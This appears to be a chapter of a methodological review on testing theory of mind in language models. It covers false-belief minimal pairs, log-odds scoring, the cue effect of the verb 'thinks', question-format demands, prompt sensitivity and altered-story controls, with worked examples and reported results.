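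### Minimal pairs and the log-odds score

Two versions of an item that differ in only one respect form a minimal pair. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote a set of stories on this principle that several later studies have reused. It has 12 scenarios, each in 16 versions, which makes 192 passages. The versions come from four two-way choices:

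- whether the main character sees the object move;
- whether the ending uses "thinks" or "goes to get";
- which of the two places the story mentions first;
- which it mentions last.

Every passage mentions each place exactly twice, so a model can't succeed by picking the more frequent one.

The tester stops the story just before the final word and reads off the probability that the model gives to each place. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, combine the two probabilities into a log-odds score:

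$$S = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{start})}{p(\text{end})}$$

The start is where the main character left the object, and the end is where it is now. A score of 0 means the model assigns both the same probability. Each additional point doubles the odds for the start, so +1 means two to one for the start and −3 means eight to one for the end. An answer counts as right if the score is above 0 in a false-belief story, or 0 or lower in a true-belief story.

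Here is an invented example, with $p(\text{box})$ and $p(\text{basket})$ in brackets:

| Ending | Sean was away | Sean watched | Effect of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "goes to get the book from the" | +1 (0.30, 0.15) | −3 (0.05, 0.40) | 4 |
| "thinks the book is in the" | +5 (0.64, 0.02) | +1 (0.40, 0.20) | 4 |
| Effect of "thinks" | 4 | 4 | |

What Sean saw changes the score by four points with either ending, so the model is equally sensitive to his knowledge in both rows. But "thinks" adds four points whatever he saw, which makes the true-belief answer in the second row wrong. A tester who only counted right answers would conclude that the model follows Sean's knowledge less well after "thinks". A tester who used only false-belief stories would find no mistakes and miss the verb's effect.

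The score doesn't measure whether the model would prefer some other word to both places, so researchers should also check what the model would write. When Trott and colleagues did this with GPT-3 in 2022, accuracy hardly changed (73.4% against 74.5%). Words that a model splits into several pieces also need care, because "basket" might be the beginning of "basketball". *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) corrects for this by counting only the probability that the word ends there.

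### The effect of "thinks"

GPT-3 leaned towards the book's real location after "goes to get" and towards its old location after "thinks". This result came from one model, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same 192 passages to 41 open-weight (downloadable) models from five families: Pythia, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. They compared the models' answers with those of 613 people from the original study, each of whom had read one passage and completed its last sentence.

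To test whether a model was sensitive to the character's knowledge, they predicted its log-odds from knowledge, verb and order of mention, then checked whether dropping knowledge made the prediction significantly worse. After correction for multiple tests, it did for 14 of the 41 models (34%), and the effect of knowledge was always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two places. The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, and people reached 82.7%.

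Both comparisons depend on which models and participants are included. The 34% depends on how many small models are in the sample, and a supplementary test of seven mostly larger models found all seven sensitive, with accuracies between 57.8% and 73.4%. The human figure excludes the 513 of 1,156 participants who failed a check on whether they had followed the story. If only answers naming neither place are excluded, people score 73.1%, slightly less than the best models. Trott and colleagues have good reasons to prefer the higher figure, since most of the failed checks suggest inattention, but the gap between people and models depends on that choice.

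People and most models named the object's old location more often after "thinks" than after "goes to get". In the regressions, a negative coefficient indicates this effect. The human coefficient was −1.02, at the 49th percentile of the models' coefficients, which ranged from −11.67 to 1.5 with a median of −1.08. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran 17 open-weight models on the same passages and found that "thinks" raised scores on false-belief items and lowered them on true-belief items. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, at the end of its initial training on raw text, got 94% of the false-belief items right with "thinks" and 54% with "goes to get". On true-belief items it got 19% with "thinks" and 90% with "goes to get". Further training to follow instructions weakened the pattern, while training for step-by-step reasoning strengthened it. But Kouwenhoven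 and colleagues scored every model on its next-word probabilities, so the reasoning models could not write out any reasoning before they answered.

They also tried to produce the effect by changing a model's internal activity. In a smaller, instruction-trained OLMo 2 model, they recorded the activity at the last word of each passage and subtracted the average for "goes to get" passages from the average for "thinks" passages. Adding this difference to the model's activity during "goes to get" stories raised its accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. Subtracting it did the opposite. This is good evidence that whatever distinguishes the two endings causes the change in answers.

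However, the endings differ in more than the verb. The "thinks" ending finishes with "is in the", while the "goes to get" ending finishes with "from the". In the example about Sean, he puts the book "in the box" and picks up a sweater "from the basket", so a model that only completed familiar phrases would favour "box" after "thinks" and "basket" after "goes to get". This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the large OLMo 2 does well on "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the", which also finishes with "in the". Testers who write new items can avoid this confound by comparing "Sean thinks the book is in the" with "Sean looks for the book in the".

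### Language statistics as an explanation

Linguists call "know" a factive verb because anyone who says "John knows that the shop is shut" is committed to the shop being shut. "Think" is non-factive and carries no such commitment. "John thinks the shop is shut" even hints that the shop may be open, because a speaker who was sure it was shut could have used "knows". Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition.

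A model could learn from text alone to associate "X thinks" with false beliefs, if writers often use the phrase when X is wrong or may be wrong. With that association, the model needs only some record of what is true. Working out what Sean knows is different because the reader has to keep track of who was where and when. In one story he is in the kitchen when the book is moved, in another he watches it happen, and the words that describe this vary between stories. Trott and colleagues suggest that this kind of tracking is harder to learn from patterns of words.

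To test the idea, they predicted people's answers from each model's log-odds for the same passage, together with the verb and the order of mention. If the log-odds already captured the full effect of the character's knowledge on human answers, adding knowledge as a separate predictor would make no difference. Adding it improved the prediction for all 41 models. Knowledge also changed people's answers much more than any model's. They conclude that statistics of language could in principle account for the verb effect in people, but not for the whole effect of knowledge.

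The second half of this conclusion depends on which models were tested. Larger models were more sensitive, and Trott and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how they were trained. A model that learned from text alone and matched people would overturn that half of the conclusion. The models' coefficients for the verb vary so widely that many possible human values would have fallen within their range. The match is consistent with people learning the hint from language, but people could also infer it on the spot by asking why the speaker didn't say "knows".

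### How the verb cue develops during training

Rivière and colleagues examined saved copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models from different points in training to see whether a model learns the plain facts of a story, which they call situation modelling, before it learns what the characters believe. To measure situation modelling, they added endings such as "The person who moved the shovel to the van was".

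Accuracy on belief questions rose late in training, and only in models that were large enough and trained on enough text. The Pythia models, which trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), stayed around chance at every size. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. The OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved towards the end of training. In the largest, accuracy on situation modelling generally rose before accuracy on belief questions and ended higher, as one would expect if a model needs the facts of a story before it can work out who has missed some of them.

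The verb cue also appeared late. Near the end of training, the model's accuracy suddenly fell on true-belief stories with "thinks" and suddenly rose on false-belief stories with "goes to get". Both changes mean the model named the old place more often, so a general drift towards that answer would produce them even if the model had learned nothing new about the characters. Only the difference in its answers between matched true- and false-belief stories can separate such a drift from better understanding.

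A further test makes it hard to argue that the model is reading well when it responds to the word "thinks". In one story, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. Marta knows where it is because she put it there. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion-parameter model gave more probability to the garage. Its answers about Marta also shifted towards the garage when David had missed the move, although his knowledge doesn't affect hers.

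The same model could usually name Marta as the one who moved the wine. When Rivière and colleagues asked who had put the wine in its original place, the model tended to name her again, even when they matched the wording of the two questions. So it got many facts right without fitting them into a consistent account of the scene. Later training improved its answers to false-belief stories with "goes to get" but did not remove the effect of "thinks".

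### Order of mention and plausible places

GPT-3 tended to favour the place that a story mentions first, a shortcut that also solves the Sally-Anne task. Mentioning the start location first raised its log-odds by 1.32, which would multiply the odds by about 3.7 if Trott and colleagues used natural logarithms. The most recently mentioned place had no significant advantage. The verb had a larger effect than order of mention, with a coefficient of 2.93, which would multiply the odds by about 19 on the same assumption.

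A model's expectations about the world can have the same effect as word order, as with Anne's fork and the kitchen. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) summarises related research on logic puzzles, in which language models, like people, tend to accept a plausible-sounding conclusion as valid whether or not it follows from the premises.

Swapping the two places gives a way to measure the push. Suppose that the story itself moves the log-odds towards the start by $k$, and that the kitchen gets a bonus of $c$ because it is the usual place for a fork. Then

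$$S_{\text{kitchen first}} = k + c, \qquad S_{\text{bedroom first}} = k - c$$

where the subscript gives the place in which Anne left the fork. If the two scores are +3 and −1, their average gives $k = 1$ and half their difference gives $c = 2$. The model would pass the original item mostly because of where forks belong. This assumes that the two influences simply add up, and that the swapped story is still natural. A fork left in a bedroom may need a reason, such as breakfast in bed, and the same reason then has to make sense in both versions.

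The 192 passages vary the order in which the places appear, but their four choices do not include a swap. In the wine story, Marta moves the bottle to the fridge to cool it better, so the fridge is both where the wine is and where many people would look. This has little effect on the comparison between true and false beliefs, because the fridge is equally attractive in both and its appeal cancels out in the difference, but it makes accuracy on false-belief items alone hard to interpret.

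### Whether to remove the cues

People respond to "thinks" as well, so removing it might remove a cue that human readers use. If a colleague says "John thinks the meeting is at three", you may well check the time because you infer that she doubts it. She would probably have put it differently if she agreed with John. Similarly, someone who hears "Sean thinks" and answers "box" may be inferring what the storyteller thinks instead of working out what Sean thinks.

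In the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) note that cognitive scientists treat a bias as a clue to how the mind works, whereas engineers treat it as an error to correct. They argue that human biases can be useful in social inference, for instance by saving effort.

But a sensible response to a phrase doesn't prove that the model has reasoned about the speaker. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models, using examples of Moore's paradox such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true, but asserting them together is absurd because asserting something normally implies that you believe it. The models mostly recognised that the sentences were odd, and rewording them made little difference. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted the sentences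 53 percentage points more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the models' answers were inconsistent, although the results so far look like reasoning about what the speaker believes. They asked the models separately what a speaker with given evidence and beliefs would say, and what evidence and beliefs could have led to each sentence. When a speaker's evidence shows that it is raining but she doesn't believe it, the models said that she would only deny the rain, but they also said that she could have uttered the paradoxical sentence. In their written reasoning, the models tended to recall the paradox and apply the rule, and the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases. Models may similarly have learned the hint in "thinks" as a fact about sentences.

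Whether a cue is a confound depends on what the tester wants to claim. A tester who claims that a model understands stories as people do should keep the cue, give the same items to people and compare the size of the effect. If "thinks" had no effect on a model, that model would be less human in this respect. If the claim is that a model keeps track of what a character knows, the cue is a confound. The tester can't really delete it, since every question needs some verb, so it is better to vary the verb and measure its effect.

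### A procedure for wording cues

1. List the cues in the draft items: the verb in the question, words such as "yet" and "confusingly", details that would go without saying, the order of the places and how usual each place is for the object.
2. Write two versions for each cue and cross them with the character's knowledge, so that both versions appear in true-belief and false-belief stories. When deleting a detail, put in an irrelevant one of the same length, or the effect of the detail will be mixed up with that of a shorter story.
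3. Use each place equally often as the start and the end, as the first and the last mentioned. Adding the swap of places to the 16 versions above gives 32 per scenario, which costs little with a model. People should see only one version each, so that they don't learn from the others.
4. Calculate the log-odds for every version. The effect of knowledge is the average score in false-belief stories minus the average in true-belief stories, and the effect of a cue is the average with it minus the average without it.
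5. Check whether the effect of knowledge changes with the cue, and report all these effects together, for the model and for people.

The base OLMo 2 models are an example of what the last step can reveal. The effects in this table are differences, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the start location. They are calculated from the accuracies that Kouwenhoven and colleagues report for the end of initial training.

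| Parameters | Accuracy on false beliefs with "thinks" | Accuracy on all items | Effect of knowledge | Effect of "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 52% | 3 | 3 |
| 7 billion | 56% | 57% | 15 | 42 |
| 13 billion | 94% | 64% | 28 | 55 |
| 32 billion | 98% | 73% | 46 | 27 |

The two largest models score almost equally well on false-belief questions with "thinks", the form many tests use. But in the smaller one, the verb changed the answer about twice as often as the character's knowledge did, while in the larger one knowledge had the bigger effect.

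## Question format and the demands it adds

The log-odds score measures how a model would continue a story, so the model never has to answer a question. Most published tests do ask a question, which the model has to understand, connect to the story and answer in the form the tester expects. A failure at any of these steps lowers its test score, even if the model has kept track of what Sean saw. These steps are auxiliary demands, and some question formats impose more of them than others.

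### One item measured two ways

A sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Hu and Levy (2023) use this example in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* to compare two ways of testing whether a model has learned the rule.

To measure probability directly, the tester gives the model those five words and reads the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The model passes if "are" is more probable.

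The alternative is a metalinguistic prompt. The tester quotes the same five words, asks which word is most likely to come next, and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" where the answer would go. To pass, the model has to recognize that the question is about the fragment, work out what would follow it, and report the result several words later. A model that did this perfectly would give the same probabilities with both methods, but nothing guarantees that it will.

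A tester can do the same with the story about Sean by giving the model the story without its last word and asking whether "box" or "basket" is more likely to come next. The question "Where will Sean look?" isn't strictly a metalinguistic prompt, because it asks about Sean rather than about words, but the model still has to interpret a question and answer in a set form.

### Three prompts against direct measurement

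Hu and Levy compared the direct method with three metalinguistic prompts. The simplest is a question followed by the sentence fragment, so the model starts writing right after the fragment. The second is an instruction to "a helpful writing assistant". The third puts the fragment before the question, so more text separates the fragment from the answer.

They used four tasks, starting with plain word prediction and moving away from it:

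- predicting the last word of a sentence, with 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items too recent to be in the models' training data;
- choosing the more plausible of two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow" or "interview";
- judging whether a single sentence, such as "Every child have studied", is good English;
- choosing the better of two sentences shown together.

The six models were three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The direct method gave the best result nearly every time. Models that did better than chance on single sentences improved when they saw both sentences of a pair.

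Hu and Levy also checked whether the methods agreed item by item. For tasks with a right and a wrong option, they calculated the difference between the two options' log probabilities under each method, then correlated these differences across methods. The correlation weakened as the prompts became less like plain continuation and as the tasks moved away from word prediction. They conclude that failing a metalinguistic prompt does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

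The direct method isn't always better, though. In a small follow-up in Mandarin Chinese, GPT-3.5 chose the right sentence from a pair about 60% of the time by direct probability and about 80% with each of the prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may do badly on a Chinese sentence with no context, and that the prompts helped by supplying more Chinese text.

### Smaller models lose more marks

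Developmental psychologists have long worried about such demands. Infants of six to nine months look towards a named object long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether demanding formats also hurt weaker language models more than stronger ones.

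They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none trained to follow instructions. For word prediction and grammar, they compared the model's direct probabilities with its answers to a metalinguistic prompt. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared having the model write the answer with having it choose between given answers. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost 13 dollars together, and the chair costs 10 dollars more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is 3 dollars, but the right answer is 1.50. In the easier format, the model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one.

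For the tasks scored as right or wrong, they measured the difference between formats in log-odds:

$$G = \log\frac{a_{\text{easy}}}{1-a_{\text{easy}}} - \log\frac{a_{\text{hard}}}{1-a_{\text{hard}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{easy}}$ and $a_{\text{hard}}$ are the model's accuracies in the less and more demanding formats. For example, using invented numbers and natural logarithms, a small model that scores 70% and 50% has a gap of 0.85, and a large one that scores 92% and 88% has a gap of 0.45.

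The gap shrank significantly with model size on three of the four tasks, but not on the set that included the coat problem. The Pythia models showed little change with size on most tasks. Hu and Frank also used two of the tasks to test one seven-billion-parameter model at several points in its training, and its abilities appeared earlier with the easier formats.

So when a tester gives a series of models the same difficult question, an ability may seem to appear suddenly at a certain size partly because models of that size can handle the question. This can't explain why accuracy on false-belief stories rose so late in the training of OLMo 2, because Rivière and colleagues measured that accuracy with next-word probabilities.

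### Larger, instruction-trained and reasoning models

In some larger models, the order is reversed. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 instruction-trained models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters on sentences whose meaning depends on stress. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher, one to her friend, and nothing to anyone else. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals and bold type.

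Scoring by direct probabilities beat chance for every model and beat prompting for the smaller ones. But Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 chose the better sentence 95.3% of the time with one prompt and 91.7% with another, far above its score from direct probabilities. Asking for a yes-or-no answer about one sentence at a time generally worked less well than showing both sentences together.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write capitals or bold type unprompted, so both sentences are improbable as output and the comparison between them is noisy. A model that reads both sentences in a prompt doesn't have this problem. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold type with random strings of punctuation, which a model would be even less likely to write. Both methods got worse, but direct probabilities got worse by more. Prompts that showed both sentences now did significantly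 better than direct probabilities in 12 combinations of model and prompt, up from five. Many false-belief stories come from templates and read stiffly, so their probabilities might be noisy for the same reason, although Pasternak didn't test any.

According to Pasternak, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) had already found a slight advantage for prompts in sufficiently large models. The paper also found no sign that a model consults its own probabilities when it judges a sentence. If that is right, a mismatch between the methods need not mean that the model misreports what it knows, because the question may draw on different knowledge.

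Direct probabilities can also fail because the tester has compared the wrong sentences. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested whether Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models infer from "The movie is good" that it isn't excellent. The direct method, which compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" as the next sentence, nearly always scored lower than prompting. But the first sentence has an extra word, which tends to make it less probable, and people who call a film good usually don't add that it isn't excellent. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model missed the implication.

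The high scores from Cho's prompts are also doubtful. When the model had to choose between the two sentences, the implied one was always option 1 in the prompts as Cho describes them, so a model that always answered "1" would have received a perfect score.

Format seems to matter less for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave theory-of-mind tests to models including GPT-5 and Claude, and found that reasoning models were more robust to changes in the prompts and stories. They think these models find the right answer more reliably, but doubt that the models reason about minds in a fundamentally new way. They could switch reasoning off entirely only in Claude, so their other comparisons are between models that differ in more than reasoning.

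### Judging a remark and responding to it

Critics of question-based tests object that testers ask the model to judge words or sentences when they could observe which words it produces. A separate objection is that testers ask what a remark means when they could observe how the model responds to it as a listener.

Suppose a friend standing near a closed window says, "It's a bit hot in here." A tester can ask a model what the friend wants, or have the model play the person sitting by the window and see what it does. A model might explain the hint perfectly when asked about it, but reply with the temperature when playing the role.

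Measuring probabilities directly addresses only the complaint about judging words. A tester could measure how likely "window" is after "She said this because she wanted him to open the", but the model would still be describing the remark from outside the conversation. To address the other complaint, the test has to put the model in the conversation, for example by letting it choose an action.

### The faux pas test, asked again

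Changing a question can also change which model seems better. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave a set of theory-of-mind tests to people and to three models in 2023. In a story from one test, Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The scored question was whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer was no.

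LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, scored perfectly in 14 of its 15 sessions and beat the human participants. GPT-4 did much worse than people, and GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right. This was surprising because LLaMA2-70B was generally the weakest of the three on the other tests.

The GPT models had usually recognised that Jill would be hurt. Asked whether Lisa knew, they mostly replied that the story didn't give enough information. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

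- the models could not infer what the speaker knew;
- they could think of the right answer but could not rank it above the alternatives;
- they ranked it first but were too cautious to commit to it.

To find out, Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every item right. GPT-3.5 also improved, but still missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases. These results support the third explanation. GPT-4's original answer was also defensible, since the story never says what Lisa knew, but its caution was scored as inability.

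In every story the speaker doesn't know, so a model that always answers "didn't know" would get full marks on the new question without reading the story. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote three versions of each of six new stories. The remark suggested that the speaker didn't know in one version, that she did in another, and neither in a neutral version.

People and both GPT models changed their answers in the right direction across all three versions. In the neutral version, GPT-4 said it was unsure in 42 of 90 responses, which is reasonable when the story gives no clue. LLaMA2-70B said "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one, but its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral version and the one in which the speaker knew.

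The models also had to say whether anyone in the story had said something they shouldn't have. This table gives the share of "yes" answers:

| | Speaker didn't know (faux pas) | Neutral | Speaker knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LLaMA2-70B answered that every story contained an offensive remark, even when there was none. Its high score on the original test probably came largely from a response bias, a tendency to give one kind of answer whatever the character knows. Strachan and colleagues call its superiority illusory. That seems fair, although the model's answers did depend somewhat on the story, and the test for a difference between the neutral and "knew" versions was inconclusive. The original format had hidden an ability in GPT-4 and made LLaMA2-70B look better than it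 was.

### Six formats for the same stories

Ma, Gao and Xu (2023), in *ToMChallenges*, put the same questions in six formats. They wrote 30 Sally-Anne stories and 30 versions of the Smarties task, an unexpected-contents test named after a sweet box with something else inside. Each story had six questions, two about facts and four about beliefs. This table shows the average accuracy of two OpenAI models:

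| Format | GPT-3.5, Sally-Anne | GPT-3.5, Smarties | GPT-4, Sally-Anne | GPT-4, Smarties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 82% | 95% | 91% | 88% |
| Fill in the blank | 93% | 96% | 99% | 88% |
| True or false | 65% | 46% | 100% | 92% |
| True or false, with step-by-step reasoning | 57% | 34% | 99% | 92% |
| Open question | 68% | 37% | 84% | 90% |
| Text completion | 92% | 78% | 92% | 84% |

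On the Smarties stories, GPT-3.5 scores nearly perfectly or very poorly depending on the question format. GPT-4 varies much less, but on the Sally-Anne stories it still drops from 100% to 84% when it has to answer an open question. No format produces the best scores throughout, so a tester can't pick a fair one in advance.

Free responses show what went wrong. Ma and colleagues sorted the errors in the open questions and text completions. For GPT-4, 45 were refusals to commit, such as answering that the context doesn't specify where Juanita would look, and 33 were real failures to separate one character's knowledge from another's. Another 11 contained invented details. A multiple-choice test would have forced GPT-4 to pick an option in the 45 cases where it refused, and it might well have picked the right one.

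Some of the Smarties errors may come from the wording of the questions. In the printed example, the question is what Juanita would expect to find "after Juanita opened the bag", and the correct answer in the key is what is on the label. A sensible reader could reply that she has just seen the contents.

Multiple choice has its own problem, a preference for certain letters or positions. Averaging over several orders, as Tong and colleagues do, shows how the model performs without favouring any position. Pasternak uses a stricter correction when probabilities are available. The model sees each item twice, once with the right answer as A (prompt $C_A$) and once with it as B (prompt $C_B$), and the item counts as correct if

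$$\log\frac{P(\text{A}\mid C_A)}{P(\text{B}\mid C_A)} + \log\frac{P(\text{B}\mid C_B)}{P(\text{A}\mid C_B)} > 0$$

Suppose an item's content adds $k$ to the log-odds of the right answer, and a bias toward the letter A adds $b$ to the log-odds of A. The log-odds of the right answer are then $k+b$ when it is labelled A and $k-b$ when it is labelled B. These sum to $2k$, so the bias cancels out. With $k=1$ and $b=3$, the model would write "A" both times and be wrong once, yet the summing rule counts the item as correct. The rule is useful for finding out what a model has picked up from a story, but it overstates how often a user would get the right answer.

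### Instructions to reason

Telling a model to think step by step has mixed effects. It didn't help GPT-3.5 on the true-or-false questions above, but Ma and colleagues allowed only 100 tokens for the reasoning and both verdicts, which may have been too few. *PILAPS* (2026) tests eight models on implied meaning in English and Chinese. Step-by-step instructions improved accuracy on a task with brief items, and theory-of-mind prompts improved it in longer dialogues. Rewording the prompts had no overall effect on accuracy, but accuracy depended more on wording with either kind of reasoning prompt than with a plain question.

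An instruction may also do part of the task for the model. *PICTURE* (2026) adds a prompt that asks which events a character does and doesn't know about. GPT-3.5 scored between 82.3% and 83.5% on ToMi's false-belief questions with six helpful wordings of this prompt, so the choice among them hardly mattered. Misleading or irrelevant wordings lowered the score. In real life, however, people have to realise without being told that what someone else saw is important. A score with such a prompt measures whether the model can work out what a character knows when told to, and testers should report it separately from the score without the prompt.

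### Sensitivity to wording and the scoring method

Some of the variation in scores between prompts comes from how answers are marked. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six general benchmarks, each in 12 prompt templates. When they marked answers by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of Gemma-2, an older Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates on a set of school science questions. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, but it fell to half a point when the model wrote its answer and another language model marked it. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

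The probability a model gives to an answer letter depends on whether it was about to write a letter at all. A prompt template that leads the model to begin with "The answer is" can therefore make comparisons between the letters' probabilities unreliable.

A model's average accuracy can stay about the same across prompt templates even when its answers to individual questions change. Human annotators marked a sample of the responses, and for 27% of the questions the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. For the hardest science questions, the figure was 48%. This matters for theory-of-mind tests, which may have only a few dozen stories and often depend on the difference between two versions of the same story.

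Prompts can also change what a model does in ways that marking can't explain. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for system prompts (general instructions that come before the question) that affect the answers despite being unrelated to the task. A language model wrote 24 candidates, a filter removed those containing task-related words, and the best five seeded the next round, for three rounds. The resulting prompts raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic to 92%, from 83% with a standard step-by-step instruction. On reasoning about murder mysteries, accuracy rose from 58% to 69% in the same comparison, although another standard prompt reached 70%.

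They also searched for prompts that would make a model choose option A. The best ones made Qwen3.5-27B choose it more than 99% of the time on difficult science questions, compared with 92% when the prompt told it to pick the first answer. These prompts were built around the theme of coming first, so they were somewhat related to the goal. Meaningless strings of characters did not have this effect.

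An irrelevant sentence in an ordinary prompt is unlikely to have such a large effect. Batorski and colleagues selected their prompts for their effects, and most of those prompts worked poorly with other models or benchmarks. But testers who try many prompts and report the best one are doing a smaller version of the same search. They should choose the prompt using one set of stories and report the score on another.

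### Choosing a format and reporting the spread

Measuring answer probabilities directly works well for open models and for short, natural endings where the two candidate words fit equally well. It works less well when the options differ in length, when the text is unlike anything the model would write, or when the right answer is something people usually leave unsaid. Measuring a reasoning model's probabilities before it has reasoned tests it in a state in which people seldom use it.

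Testers often have to rely on the model's answers to questions because companies restrict access to the probabilities of commercial models. OpenAI removed the option to look up arbitrary probabilities for one GPT-3.5 model two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Asking the same question many times in fresh sessions gives a rough substitute. If a model answers "box" in 80 of 100 sessions, the estimated odds of that answer are four to one, but the estimate is still affected by the demands of the question.

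When only the model's answers are available, the tester should vary the question format and report how much the result changes. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) offers five prompts: a plain question, one with the instruction moved to the front, one with three solved examples, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one with no instruction beyond "The answer is". *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses three prompts that differ more from each other: a bare question, an expert role with a prescribed method, and an order to reply with only a letter. For a false-belief test, an open question and a sentence to complete would also be useful.

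For $n$ formats with accuracies $A_1,\dots,A_n$ and mean $\bar{A}$, the spread is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i-\bar{A})^2}$$

Over the six formats in *ToMChallenges*, GPT-4 averages 94% on the Sally-Anne stories with a spread of 6 points, and GPT-3.5 averages 76% with a spread of 14. Testers should report the lowest and highest scores along with the average, because the average depends on which formats they include. Raw scores are also not strictly comparable across formats, since guessing gets half of the two-option questions right and almost none of the open ones.

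Testers learn more by calculating the effect of the character's knowledge separately in each format. As with wording cues, a bias towards one place then distorts the result less, unless it is so strong that the model gives the same answer every time. If the effect is large in all formats, the result doesn't depend on how the tester asked. If it appears in only one or two, the tester should find out whether the other formats are too demanding or the formats that show the effect give the answer away.

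Some researchers object that direct probabilities measure the wrong thing, because people use chatbots by asking them questions. Knowledge that a model can't use when asked is of little help to the person asking. Pasternak defends prompts for a different reason, comparing prompts to comprehension tests and direct probabilities to production tests, and argues that a full picture needs both.

The objection is strong when the claim is about how a product behaves. A parent who asks a chatbot whether Lisa knew about the curtains gets the cautious answer, regardless of how GPT-4 would have answered a question about likelihood. The objection is weaker when the claim is that a model cannot represent what Lisa knew, because a tester who relied on GPT-4's original score would have reached the wrong conclusion.

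## Control conditions: altered stories, true beliefs and non-mental versions

A model that gives the right answer in every question format may have worked out what Sean knows, or it may have seen many similar stories in training and learned how they usually end. Changing the question can't separate these explanations, because both predict the same answer. The tester has to change the story so that reasoning about the character and remembering the usual plot lead to different answers.

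### Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's alterations

Much of the work on such controls goes back to a dispute in early 2023. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested a series of models on 40 false-belief tasks, and the character was mistaken in every one. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of the tasks, roughly like children of three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, like six-year-olds.

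*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on stories with small changes. One story is about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Sam couldn't see inside the bag, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the probability of "chocolate" was still 95%.

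The change did affect the model's predictions for a second ending, which tests the belief indirectly by saying that Sam is delighted to have found the bag and "she loves eating" something. The transparent plastic lowered the probability of "chocolate" from 82% to 36%, and "popcorn" became more likely. An earlier version of the paper also reported an error on this ending, but Ullman traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt, which was enough to make "chocolate" the more likely word.

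Other alterations use a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer for endings about what the character believes or thinks.

| Alteration | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam it is popcorn, and she believes the friend | chocolate | 97% |
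| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are a glass chest and a clear plastic box | chest | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, in plain view | basket | 97% |
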